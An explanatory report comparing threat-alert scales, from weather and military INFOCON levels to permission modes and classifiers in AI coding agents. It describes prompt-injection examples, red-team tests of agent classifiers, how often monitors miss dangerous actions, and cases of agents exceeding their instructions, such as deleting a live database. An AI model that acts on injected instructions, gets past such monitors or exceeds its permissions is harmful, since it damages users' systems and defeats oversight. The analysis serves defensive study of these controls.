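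The odd order comes from the scale's history. Until October 2014 the outlook had four categories: "see text", Slight, Moderate and High. The National Weather Service then replaced "see text" with Marginal and added Enhanced for days at the upper end of Slight. Moderate was already the next level up, so Enhanced had to go below it. Weather Underground warned at the time that "slight" could sound dismissive and that "moderate" might not sound as serious as it should, but noted that the forecasters had preferred to refine a familiar scale.

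At least nine studies have since examined how people interpret the outlook's words and colours. In one, a representative sample of American adults ranked both by risk. They put the colours in roughly the intended order but swapped several of the words. The colours run from green through yellow, orange and red to magenta, so most of the sequence is familiar from traffic lights, but the outlook ranks "moderate" above "enhanced", an order that ordinary English doesn't suggest.

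People understand the avalanche words better, but not perfectly. Morgan and colleagues gave the words in random order to people who did not normally read avalanche forecasts, and 26 of the 35 who completed the task sorted them correctly. Seven of the nine who failed misplaced Considerable, and five of those swapped it with High. The sample is tiny, but confusion about Considerable matters because most fatal accidents happen at that level.

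Better definitions may not make up for a poor label. In 2009 the polling firm Ipsos Reid tested new descriptions of the avalanche levels. People who saw only the new description of Considerable chose safer terrain than people who saw the old one. When the word "Considerable" appeared beside the description, they went back to their original choices.

The storm outlook still uses the same five labels, with Moderate in fourth place. In August 2026, Pelorus and Ironside's *Understanding SPC Severe Weather Outlooks* described new versions of the maps that add information about how intense the storms may be. In 2002, psychologists had similarly asked for the American terrorism alert to separate likelihood from severity.

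## The Pentagon's alert levels for computer networks

In the late 1990s the United States military created an alert scale for its own computers. Administrators could enforce the scale directly, for example by disconnecting a network. It is the closest precedent for a system that tightens an AI agent's permissions when the threat rises.

### Levels that followed the threat

Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, devised the information operations condition (INFOCON) for its own systems. Nextgov's *Cyberattacks spur new warning system* described five levels, from Normal through Alpha, Bravo and Charlie to Delta, and measures that included disconnecting from the internet. In March 1999 the Joint Chiefs of Staff memorandum *Information Operations Condition* extended the scheme to the whole Department of Defense.

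| Level | Signs that could justify it | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No significant activity | Identify critical systems; back up files; install patches |
| Alpha | A general warning; a planned military operation; scans that suggest surveillance | Review logs and back up critical files more often |
| Bravo | A warning that names a target; an attempted break-in with no effect on operations | Check critical systems immediately; disconnect unneeded dial-up lines |
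| Charlie | An attack with limited effect on operations | Restrict traffic to essential messages; disconnect non-critical networks |
| Delta | Successful attacks that affect operations | Isolate compromised systems; work by hand or on stand-alone machines |

Each level combined a threat level with a response level. The signs were guidance rather than fixed thresholds, and the measures were normally recommendations. A local commander could set a higher level than the department's but not a lower one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that excessive countermeasures could disrupt the military's own communications and so help the attacker. They also warned that an attack might leave little time to react. Yet most of the signs for Charlie and Delta were attacks that had already done some harm.

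In May 2000 the "ILOVEYOU" virus spread around the world by e-mail. The Defense Department took several hours to recommend an alert level, according to *Information Security* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Meanwhile, individual commands chose their own levels. Some changed almost nothing, while others cut off all e-mail and could no longer get news of the attack. The alert system had no guidance on which level suited a virus, and it left most decisions about countermeasures to local administrators.

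According to the same report, the department confirmed 118 intrusions in 1999 and said that more than 94% of them could have been prevented if organisations had followed security advice that was already available. Routine maintenance would have stopped those intrusions without anyone raising an alert.

It was also unclear how much the higher levels would interfere with military work. *Experimentation Methodology for Evaluating Operational INFOCON Implementations* (Kimmel, 2001) describes a laboratory test from May 2000 in which seven naval officers ran a simulated command centre. They worked through five sessions of about three hours, one at each level, with fewer network connections each time. Their comments suggested that they could do their jobs until the level reached Charlie or Delta, and they estimated that tasks took longest at Delta.

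The officers' workload was highest at Normal, and their awareness of the situation improved up to Bravo. The restrictions are unlikely to have helped them. The officers worked through the levels in ascending order and were still learning the equipment in the early sessions, so practice probably hid some of the burden of the later restrictions. The senior analyst expected supply, medical services and the crew's e-mail to suffer even at Alpha or Bravo, depending on how long the level lasted.

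### Cleaning the network on a schedule

In January 2006 U.S. Strategic Command, which by then ran the scheme for the whole department, issued new rules. *Department of Defense (DOD) Information Operations Condition (INFOCON) System Procedures* (2006) called the old approach "threat-based" and reactive, and the new one "readiness-based" and proactive. Its main reason for the change was that "a determined intruder will always compromise a networked system", so commanders needed a way to keep their networks in order "independent of network attacks or threats".

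The method relies on the traces that intruders leave, such as a new user account, extra permissions or a hidden program, which are hard to spot without an earlier record for comparison. Administrators take a snapshot of each machine's accounts, permissions, programs and open connections while it is known to be clean. They update the snapshot after every authorised change. At intervals set by the alert level, they compare the machine with the snapshot, investigate any unexplained differences and, at most levels, reload the clean configuration. The new levels ran from 5 for normal readiness to 1 for maximum readiness.

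| Level | Interval | Main task | Effect on users | Effect on administrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 days | Check for changes and reload the clean configuration | Normal service | Routine work |
| 4 | 90 days | Find and remove unauthorised changes | Negligible | More frequent checks |
| 3 | 60 days | Reload the clean configuration | Minor | More frequent reloading |
| 2 | 30 days | Also rebuild certain key servers | Could be significant for short periods | Heavier work, with more planning and training |
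| 1 | 15 days | Also reload operating systems on key servers | Could be significant for short periods | Significant |

Suppose an intruder breaks in unnoticed at a random moment, and the next reload removes everything they installed. On average, they keep their access for half the interval, which is 90 days at level 5 and 7.5 days at level 1. This works even if nobody detects the intruder, but at level 1 administrators have to complete about 24 cycles a year instead of two.

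Reloading a machine requires a snapshot from before the break-in, since otherwise administrators would restore the intruder's changes. They must also fix the weakness that let the intruder in. The directive warned that a clean machine could be reinfected from other military networks that it trusted. An intruder can also copy many files in a week, and reloading the machine can't recover them.

U.S. Strategic Command wanted the levels to burden administrators rather than users, and it said they should not cause a "self-imposed denial of service". Commanders could still block addresses or close connections, but only as separate, narrow measures against a particular threat, which the command called Tailored Readiness Options. One sample option, which closely resembles restricting an AI agent, cut permissions to the minimum for everyone except the most trusted administrators and restored them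 only after face-to-face contact.

Commanders were supposed to raise the level mainly before an operation that depended on the network, early enough to complete one full cycle. They were also supposed to raise it at random times, so that an enemy could not take a rise as a sign of a coming operation. They could still respond to threats as well. After a worldwide computer worm, for example, a commander could use level 4 for a single cycle to clean up. Anyone who raised the level was supposed to set conditions for lowering it again.

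### Restrictions in practice

In mid-November 2006, the military's network task force raised the alert level from 5 to 4, citing "continuing and sophisticated threats" (Nextgov, *DOD bars use of HTML e-mail, Outlook Web Access*, 2006). An attack had just forced the Naval War College to take its systems offline, but a spokesman denied that the two were connected.

Level 4 was supposed to have a negligible effect on users, but under it the military blocked formatted e-mail and banned webmail, which 4,500 employees at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia mainly used to read their messages. Vance Air Force Base's *INFOCON Change alters Vance network operations* (2006) also announced longer passwords and said webmail would stay off until a secure version was ready. The Air Force's training command later allowed formatted e-mail again. Plain text had "hampered some mission processes", according to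 the command's *User responsibility can lessen risks, keep the color in e-mail communication*.

Most of these restrictions look more like tailored options than the standard tasks for level 4. But both Vance and the training command told users that the restrictions came with the new level, so the "readiness-based" scheme must have felt to them much like the old one. In April 2010, *INFOCON aids in protecting vital info* (Cartagena, 2010), an article from an American air base in Germany, still explained the levels as a scale of threats, using definitions from Wikipedia.

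The military also continued to raise the level in response to attacks. In November 2008 Strategic Command raised it because of a worm named agent.btz, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported, and the military banned external drives worldwide. The ban made it harder for officers in Iraq and Afghanistan, who often carried such drives, to share information. It lasted until February 2010, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*.

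The ban came only after the worm had got in, as any measure triggered by detection would. Scheduled cleaning would have removed the worm from a computer even if nobody had noticed it. But agent.btz copied itself between drives and computers, so the military also needed to stop the use of drives, or the next infected one would have brought the worm back.

The same is true of an AI agent. A company could wipe an agent's memory and replace its passwords every night, which would remove a hostile instruction that nobody had found. But if the message containing that instruction were still in the inbox, the agent could read it again in the morning. A nightly reset also would not have prevented a sudden accident like the one at PocketOS.

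### The current scheme and the missing evaluation

In *Aggression in Cyberspace*, a Naval War College paper, Coppinger (2010) argued that INFOCON was becoming obsolete. It covered computer upkeep but had no measures against the attacker, and it ignored other networks such as mobile phones. Coppinger proposed a broader scale that would include offensive action.

The Pentagon now uses Cyberspace Protection Conditions (CPCON), which also run from 5 to 1. According to a Department of Defense training sheet for 2026, the level determines which work has priority. Levels 5 and 4 cover all functions, level 3 covers critical, essential and support functions, level 2 covers critical and essential functions, and level 1 covers only critical functions. Users may lose services as the alert rises toward level 1, so the burden again falls on them, as it did at Charlie in 1999.

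Timmons, Lukaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)*, found much the same faults as GAO had 24 years earlier. Operators apply a level differently on different systems and make the changes slowly by hand, and their superiors rely on the operators' own reports to know whether they have complied. The team's prototype changes the network's settings once a person approves a new level, then scans the network to check that the change worked. It succeeded on a small simulated network running on three laptops, but the team did not compare it with staff doing the same work by hand.

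Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether any version of the scheme reduced the harm from attacks. The 1999 memorandum included a request for commands to report on the scheme's effectiveness. Two years later, GAO found that the department had no department-wide measures of how well it responded to attacks, and GAO did not test this itself. The reasoning behind the 2006 cycles is sound, but it isn't backed by evidence that intruders lost access sooner.

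### Weighing each request

An alert level usually puts the same restriction on many people, including some whose work is urgent. In *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* (2009), Robert McGraw of the National Security Agency proposed judging each request separately by comparing estimates of security risk and operational need. Security risk depends on the person's trustworthiness, the sensitivity of the information and how well the person's computer can protect it. Operational need depends on the person's role and how much the operation relies on the information.

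The organisation sets a normal limit and a maximum limit on risk. If the risk is below the normal limit, a person needs only an ordinary reason to see the information. If it is between the two limits, the need must be critical. A longer paper on the model, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, explains how current conditions change the decision. Signs of a cyber attack could tighten the rules, while a report that troops are under fire could give more weight to a person's need for the information.

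In a hypothetical example, an officer at a remote base asks for a map of supply routes. The system scores risk and need from 0 to 100. An ordinary need starts at 20 and a critical need at 70, and the maximum risk is 80. During a cyber attack, the organisation's policy lowers the normal risk limit from 40 to 20.

| Situation | Risk | Normal risk limit | Need | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 30 | 40 | 30 | Allow |
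| Network under attack | 30 | 20 | 30 | Refuse |
| Network still under attack, and a convoy needs a new route to escape enemy fire | 30 | 20 | 90 | Allow |

The officer, the computer and the map are the same each time. If the system detected that an enemy probably controlled the officer's computer, the risk might rise to 90, and it would deny the request however badly the convoy needed the map. Some recent designs for AI agents also adjust access as signs of risk change.

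McGraw listed the obstacles:

- collecting all the data that such decisions need
- calculating the risk of every request in real time
- determining operational need
- measuring trust in people other than by their security clearance
- measuring trust in computers and software
- finding out where a computer is and how great the threat is there
- learning from past decisions
- revoking access to information

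The longer paper adds that someone must translate officials' intentions into rules a computer can apply, and resolve conflicts between rules from different authorities. It also predicts resistance from people used to the idea that only those with a clearance may see classified information. It projects full implementation no earlier than 2016.

Need may be the hardest of these to measure for AI agents, because a hostile message can describe any request as an emergency. The paper allows for another person or an automated service to confirm the need, which would help if the attacker could not also influence that person or service. The model also has the weakness that Strategic Command tried to avoid in 2006. It tightens the rules only after someone notices an attack, so an undetected intruder faces the normal limits.

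## Permission modes in coding agents

Developers who use a coding agent no longer have to approve each risky action themselves. They can have a classifier, a second model, allow or block each proposed action, or they can switch off almost all the checks. The classifier evaluates each action much as McGraw's access system would have evaluated each request for information. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer these permission levels, and both companies have published figures on how people use them.

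### Six modes in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes. Each sets what the agent may do without asking the user.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The user approves or rejects each one |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and simple file commands within the project folder | The user approves or rejects each one |
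| Plan | Reading, and exploratory commands that the classifier approves | Edits wait until the user approves a written plan |
| Auto | Reading, editing within the project folder, and anything else the classifier approves | The classifier blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions that the user approved in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass | Almost everything | A few exceptions still need approval |

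The modes do not form a single scale from strict to loose. Manual and "don't ask" allow roughly the same actions without asking, but Manual prompts the user to approve the rest, while "don't ask" refuses them. "Don't ask" is meant for automated jobs, where no one would be there to answer a prompt.

Manual was the starting mode until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The change reached every plan on 25 September, according to timwei's *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (2026), a post on a Taiwanese developers' site. Automated runs still start in Manual unless someone chooses another mode.

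In auto mode, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. If the user or the company has written a rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires a question, that rule usually settles the matter.
2. Reading files and editing them within the project folder go ahead, except for edits to protected files such as the agent's own settings.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.
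4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a command approved, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes can't determine whether the agent looked up or guessed the name of a job it is trying to delete.

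The classifier works in two stages. In Anthropic's March tests, a quick filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. But the slower check also approved some dangerous actions that the filter had rightly flagged. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, this raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

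### Blocks that hold in every mode

A deny rule forbids a particular action even in bypass mode, although an add-on the user has installed can still approve some of the forbidden calls. Claude Code also never automatically approves an action covered by an "ask" rule, or a tool that needs an answer from a person.

In auto and bypass modes, Anthropic's software asks the user before running a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. The request appears in the terminal with a two-minute countdown, and the software treats silence as a refusal. After three unanswered requests, it refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message.

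Even this block can be turned off in bypass mode, using a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". The block also covers only certain deletion commands, and other commands can destroy the same folders. The protections that apply in every mode would stop a call like the one that deleted PocketOS's database only if the company had written a rule against it. In auto mode, however, the classifier's standard instructions cover mass deletion of cloud storage.

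Users can also set a limit in conversation. If they tell the agent not to publish its changes, the classifier blocks any attempt to do so until they lift the restriction. The agent can't decide for itself that a condition for lifting it has been met. But the classifier has to find the instruction in the conversation each time, so the restriction is lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

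### Two separate controls in Codex

Codex has separate controls for what the agent can access and when it has to ask for approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the first the sandbox mode. The operating system enforces this mode, which can limit the agent to reading files, let it write within the project folder, or remove the limits altogether. The second, the approval policy, determines whether the agent may ask to go beyond the sandbox. If a developer lets the agent write in the project folder and sets approvals to "never", the agent works without interruption but can't write outside the folder.

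Claude Code's permission modes don't set its sandbox. In the Codex desktop app, each menu choice sets both the sandbox and the approval policy. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese edition of the documentation, lists three choices.

| Mode | Where the agent can work freely | Who reviews requests to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | The project folder, without internet access | The user |
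| Auto-review | The same | A separate reviewing agent |
| Full access | The whole computer and the internet | Nobody |

Desktop users have to enable Auto-review and full access in the settings before either appears on the menu. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, OpenAI had also dropped its "full-auto" shortcut and retired a policy under which the agent asked before running any command not on a trusted list. OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own staff and does not allow them to use the mode that has no sandbox, according to the settings in its *Running Codex safely*.

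The sandbox makes many actions safe enough to run without review, so few requests remain. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713. The coding agent found a safer way after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three.

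### How well people review requests

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it had reported in March. It took this as a sign that many people were approving requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show that. Nearly all requests are harmless, so a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99.1%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent writes in plan mode. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and people probably read it more closely. But they can also reject a plan because they would rather build the feature differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how alert they are to danger.

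A controlled experiment provides much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

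The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, and the other figures in this table follow from Anthropic's totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

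Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. For someone who has answered 50 harmless requests, the false alarm ratio is at least 98%, compared with about 75% for American tornado warnings. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation for so wide a gap, but some of it may arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

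The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes are often harder to spot.

That last point also affects the classifier's score. The researchers wrote the dangerous commands and swapped them in, so the commands probably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, and the classifier checks for that kind of mismatch. When an agent goes too far while trying to help, its actions look more like part of the job, and in March the classifier missed 17% of them. OpenAI's reviewing agent missed about 10% of the synthetic cases in which Trębacz and colleagues had an agent exceed its instructions.

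The testers caught about one in seven dangerous commands, and developers may do better in their own work. But even at three times the testers' rate, they would catch only about 41%. The experiment is good evidence that a person who answers requests all day is a weak safeguard. It didn't measure how well someone who reads every command would do, and Anthropic conceded in March that replacing such a person with the classifier was arguably a step backwards.

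### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately rated how clearly the user had asked for the action.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates among all sessions, flagged or not, are presumably much lower.

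The comparison is weaker because users chose their own modes. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each command himself when he is changing live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious, which could explain some or all of the difference.

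Two outside companies, both working for or with Anthropic, tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

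Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, or 720 attempts for each model and setting.

| Agent | With automatic review | With the checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The result of zero successful attacks with auto mode is limited evidence that it works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex result is stronger evidence for automatic review, which cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. That result is less useful for ranking the two products, because Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with a common one, which removed some of their safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

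Almost all the evidence for Claude Code's auto mode comes from Anthropic or from tests it arranged, and the company benefits when people let its agent run for longer. Anthropic says teams and businesses that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The planted-command experiment is still persuasive because its result is too large for any of these weaknesses to explain.

### Permissions that loosen and stay loose

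A user who tires of answering permission requests can tell Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its terminal version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs code in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

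Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of all users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell if the shares cover everyone, and about a quarter had if they cover only rule writers. The share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

Other users skipped the requests altogether. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits among OpenAI's staff, where a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always let the agent start a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals.

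These rules can stay loose because nothing prompts anyone to remove them. A developer may allow Python for an afternoon's work, but the rule stays in the settings file. Tightening it would immediately bring back interruptions, while the harm from waiting too long is uncertain and in the future. Neither company reports how many users later delete such a rule, although the rising share suggests that users add rules faster than they remove them.

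Several features of Claude Code make it easy to loosen permissions. A request to run a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Once the user accepts the warning about bypass mode, later sessions usually skip it. Anthropic sets some limits. A session that started without bypass mode available can't switch to it later, and a project's settings file can't make a terminal session start in auto or bypass mode. If it could, anyone who downloaded a stranger's project might also be accepting the permission level that the stranger chose.

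Anthropic's advice has loosened too. In March 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. By September, the documentation did not require isolation and described a sandbox as an extra layer of defence. The change may be justified, because the classifier had improved over those six months and the company had far more test results, but a user who never opened the settings had gone from approving every edit to approving almost nothing.

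Some people tighten permissions for particular work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, a platform manager set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't typical, but they show that experienced users will accept interruptions when a mistake would embarrass them or break something important.

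### From auto back to manual

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Any action that goes through resets the consecutive count but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a request. Users can't change either limit.

Some limit is necessary, because an agent that can keep trying may eventually get something past the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions, as in the experiment, and the agent tries ten different ones. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is:

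1 − 0.89¹⁰ ≈ 69%

The true figure is probably lower, because the attempts would be similar and the classifier would often block them all for the same reason. With three attempts, the same calculation gives about 30%.

It is less clear that the user should take over at that point. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier had blocked, or 85%. If the classifier is right to block a command, most people would still approve it when given the decision. A single approval then restores auto mode, with no waiting period.

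The classifier may also be wrong. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean it lacks information about the user's systems. It may not know, for example, that a storage account belongs to the company, but the user does. Such mistakes tend to come in runs because the agent keeps needing the same account. The agent could also reach the limit of 20 blocks by accident. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, that would take about 5,000 of them.

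The user may also be more attentive than the testers were. Someone who has seen three blocks in a row has reason to look closely at the next request, and hasn't just approved 50 others. But the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so people can miss most of them without being fatigued. Anthropic gives no figure for how well people judge the requests that follow a pause.

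In Codex, an automatic reviewer interrupts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The reviewer takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't allow user overrides.

Codex's design is better for dangerous actions because the user supplies the missing information without replacing the reviewer. It is worse for a developer who leaves the agent running overnight, since the agent may stop hours before the developer returns. Claude Code has a similar override, which lets users open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry. If auto mode stayed on after repeated blocks and sent users to that list, they could correct the classifier's mistakes without taking over the reviewing.

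For unattended runs, Anthropic has moved in the other direction. In March, Claude Code ended the run when the agent reached either limit. By November, it refused the action and let the agent continue. This keeps long jobs running, but an agent acting on hostile instructions can keep trying with nobody there to notice.

### Switching auto mode off centrally

Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its servers. New sessions that would have started in auto mode then start in Manual. A session that has received the switch-off keeps auto mode off until the session ends, so the user has to start a new session to use auto mode after Anthropic restores it.

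A company's administrator can also turn off auto mode for staff with a central setting. The setting removes auto mode from the menu, and running sessions leave auto mode when the setting reaches them. Before version 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until it ended, so an agent started before the change could have worked through the night at the old permission level. The documentation mentions no expiry date for either way of turning off auto mode, so someone has to remember to lift the administrator's restriction.

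Both kinds return users to Manual, which can make an agent less restricted. Claude Code suspends the user's broad allow-rules during auto mode, because they would let commands skip the classifier, and restores them afterward. If a developer once allowed every Python command, switching off auto mode removes the classifier and lets the agent run Python programs with no check. Between a quarter and a half of users had rules that broad in June, depending on how one reads Anthropic's figures. If an administrator had switched off auto mode during an attack, those users' agents would have become less restricted.

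The administrator could avoid this with deny rules for the actions the attack involves, since those rules apply in every mode. Bypass mode also needs attention because it has a separate central setting. If the administrator turns off only auto mode, people who dislike the extra requests can start their next session in bypass mode, with hardly any checks.

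## Restricting agents when risk signals rise

A coding agent's permission mode does not include an estimate of current risk. Microsoft estimates that risk for agents that companies run on its systems, and companies can use the estimate to cut off an agent when its risk rating rises. OpenAI offers a stricter mode but leaves users to decide when they need it. Researchers have designed systems that adjust restrictions more finely, sometimes from one action to the next.

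### Microsoft's risk ratings

Companies use Microsoft Entra to control who can sign in to their systems. Entra can give an AI agent its own identity, much like an employee's account. Its ID Protection service learns what each agent normally does, looks for unusual activity and rates the agent's risk as low, medium or high. Microsoft lists six signals that can contribute to the rating.

| Signal | What it may mean |
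|---|---|
| The agent tries to reach resources it doesn't usually use | An attacker is looking for sensitive data |
| It signs in much more often than usual | An attacker is using automated tools |
| It tries and fails to reach resources it has no permission to use | An attacker is reusing the agent's credentials |
| It signs in on behalf of a user whose account is rated risky | An attacker is exploiting the agent through a stolen account |
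| Its activity matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft | A known kind of attack is under way |
| An administrator confirms that the agent is compromised | Someone has already investigated |

Microsoft detects all of these after the event. Its general guide to risk detections says such findings can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. A rating that slow can't prevent a sudden accident, but it could be used to cut off an intruder who misuses an agent for weeks.

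The levels show how confident Microsoft is that an account is compromised, not how much harm a compromise could do. According to Microsoft, High means it is highly confident, Medium means it has found moderate anomalies but is less confident, and Low means it is less confident still. An agent that pays invoices and one that reads the canteen menu could therefore get the same rating from the same evidence. In public alert terms, this is a threat level based only on likelihood.

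The rating doesn't restrict anything until a company connects it to an access policy. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent could keep its access indefinitely, even after the service flagged it. Microsoft supplies a managed policy that blocks high-risk agents, and companies can choose to block medium-risk ones too. The template for companies that create their own policy also blocks only high-risk agents. It starts in report-only mode, so administrators can see what the policy would block before they enforce it.

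Under the standard policy, three levels produce only two outcomes. An agent rated Low or Medium keeps all its access, and an agent rated High loses it. Similarly, the Substantial and Severe levels on Britain's terrorism scale call for the same response from businesses.

A policy for agent identities also doesn't cover what Microsoft calls agent users, a separate type of identity with its own access to mailboxes, calendars and shared documents, so a company needs a second policy for them. Without it, the company would leave out the agents that can do some of the worst damage, because an attacker who controls one can write to staff as a trusted colleague.

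### How a rating ends

Agents get access without an interactive sign-in, so they can't clear their own risk rating as employees often can, by changing a password or confirming their identity on a second device. An administrator has to decide instead. Marking the agent as safe resets the rating to none and tells the service to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk also closes the case, but the service continues to flag similar activity. Confirming that the agent is compromised sets the rating to High.

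Microsoft's general rule is that low risk ratings expire after six months, while medium and high ratings remain until someone resolves or dismisses them. The rule refers to users, and Microsoft's guide to agent ratings gives no expiry for any level. In the log format for risky agents, the only explanations Microsoft names for a rating are an administrator's verdicts that the agent is compromised or safe. It is unclear whether agents' low ratings expire, and a company should assume that medium and high ones do not.

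A good reason not to let ratings lapse quickly is that intruders often stay in a company's systems for a long time before stepping up an attack, according to Microsoft's *Dismiss user risk known issues*, a guide written before low ratings began to lapse. Similarly, the scientists at Pinatubo used waiting periods because a volcano can go quiet just before it erupts.

Microsoft keeps the detections behind an agent's risk rating for only 90 days. If the service flags an agent in January and nobody deals with it, the agent could still have the rating in May, after the evidence is gone. The administrator would then have little basis for deciding whether the danger had passed.

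Medium ratings seem the most likely to be forgotten. When a high rating stops an agent from working, its owner will probably complain, but a medium rating causes no inconvenience under the standard policy. If the company decided during an attack to block medium-risk agents too, it would block all the agents with old medium ratings that nobody had cleared, all at once.

The number of agents makes careful review harder. Companies registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing them, between May and November 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). If one in a thousand received a mistaken risk rating, administrators would have more than 50,000 ratings to correct.

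In November Microsoft (2026) also announced a preview of temporary privileged access for agents. Here the time limit applies to the extra permission rather than to a restriction. If the responsible administrator is away when the time runs out, the agent loses access, whereas it would gain access if a restriction expired.

### A stricter mode that people choose

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations' ChatGPT accounts in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant to stop prompt injection from leaking private data. For example, an attacker might hide text on a web page that instructs ChatGPT to open a web address ending with the user's salary. Opening it would send the salary to whoever runs the site at that address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no such request leaves OpenAI's network.

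OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page updated in early December 2026, describes the restrictions.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in regular responses |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | No network access |
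| File downloads for data analysis | Off, although users can still upload files |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
| Connected apps in managed workplaces | The administrator decides |

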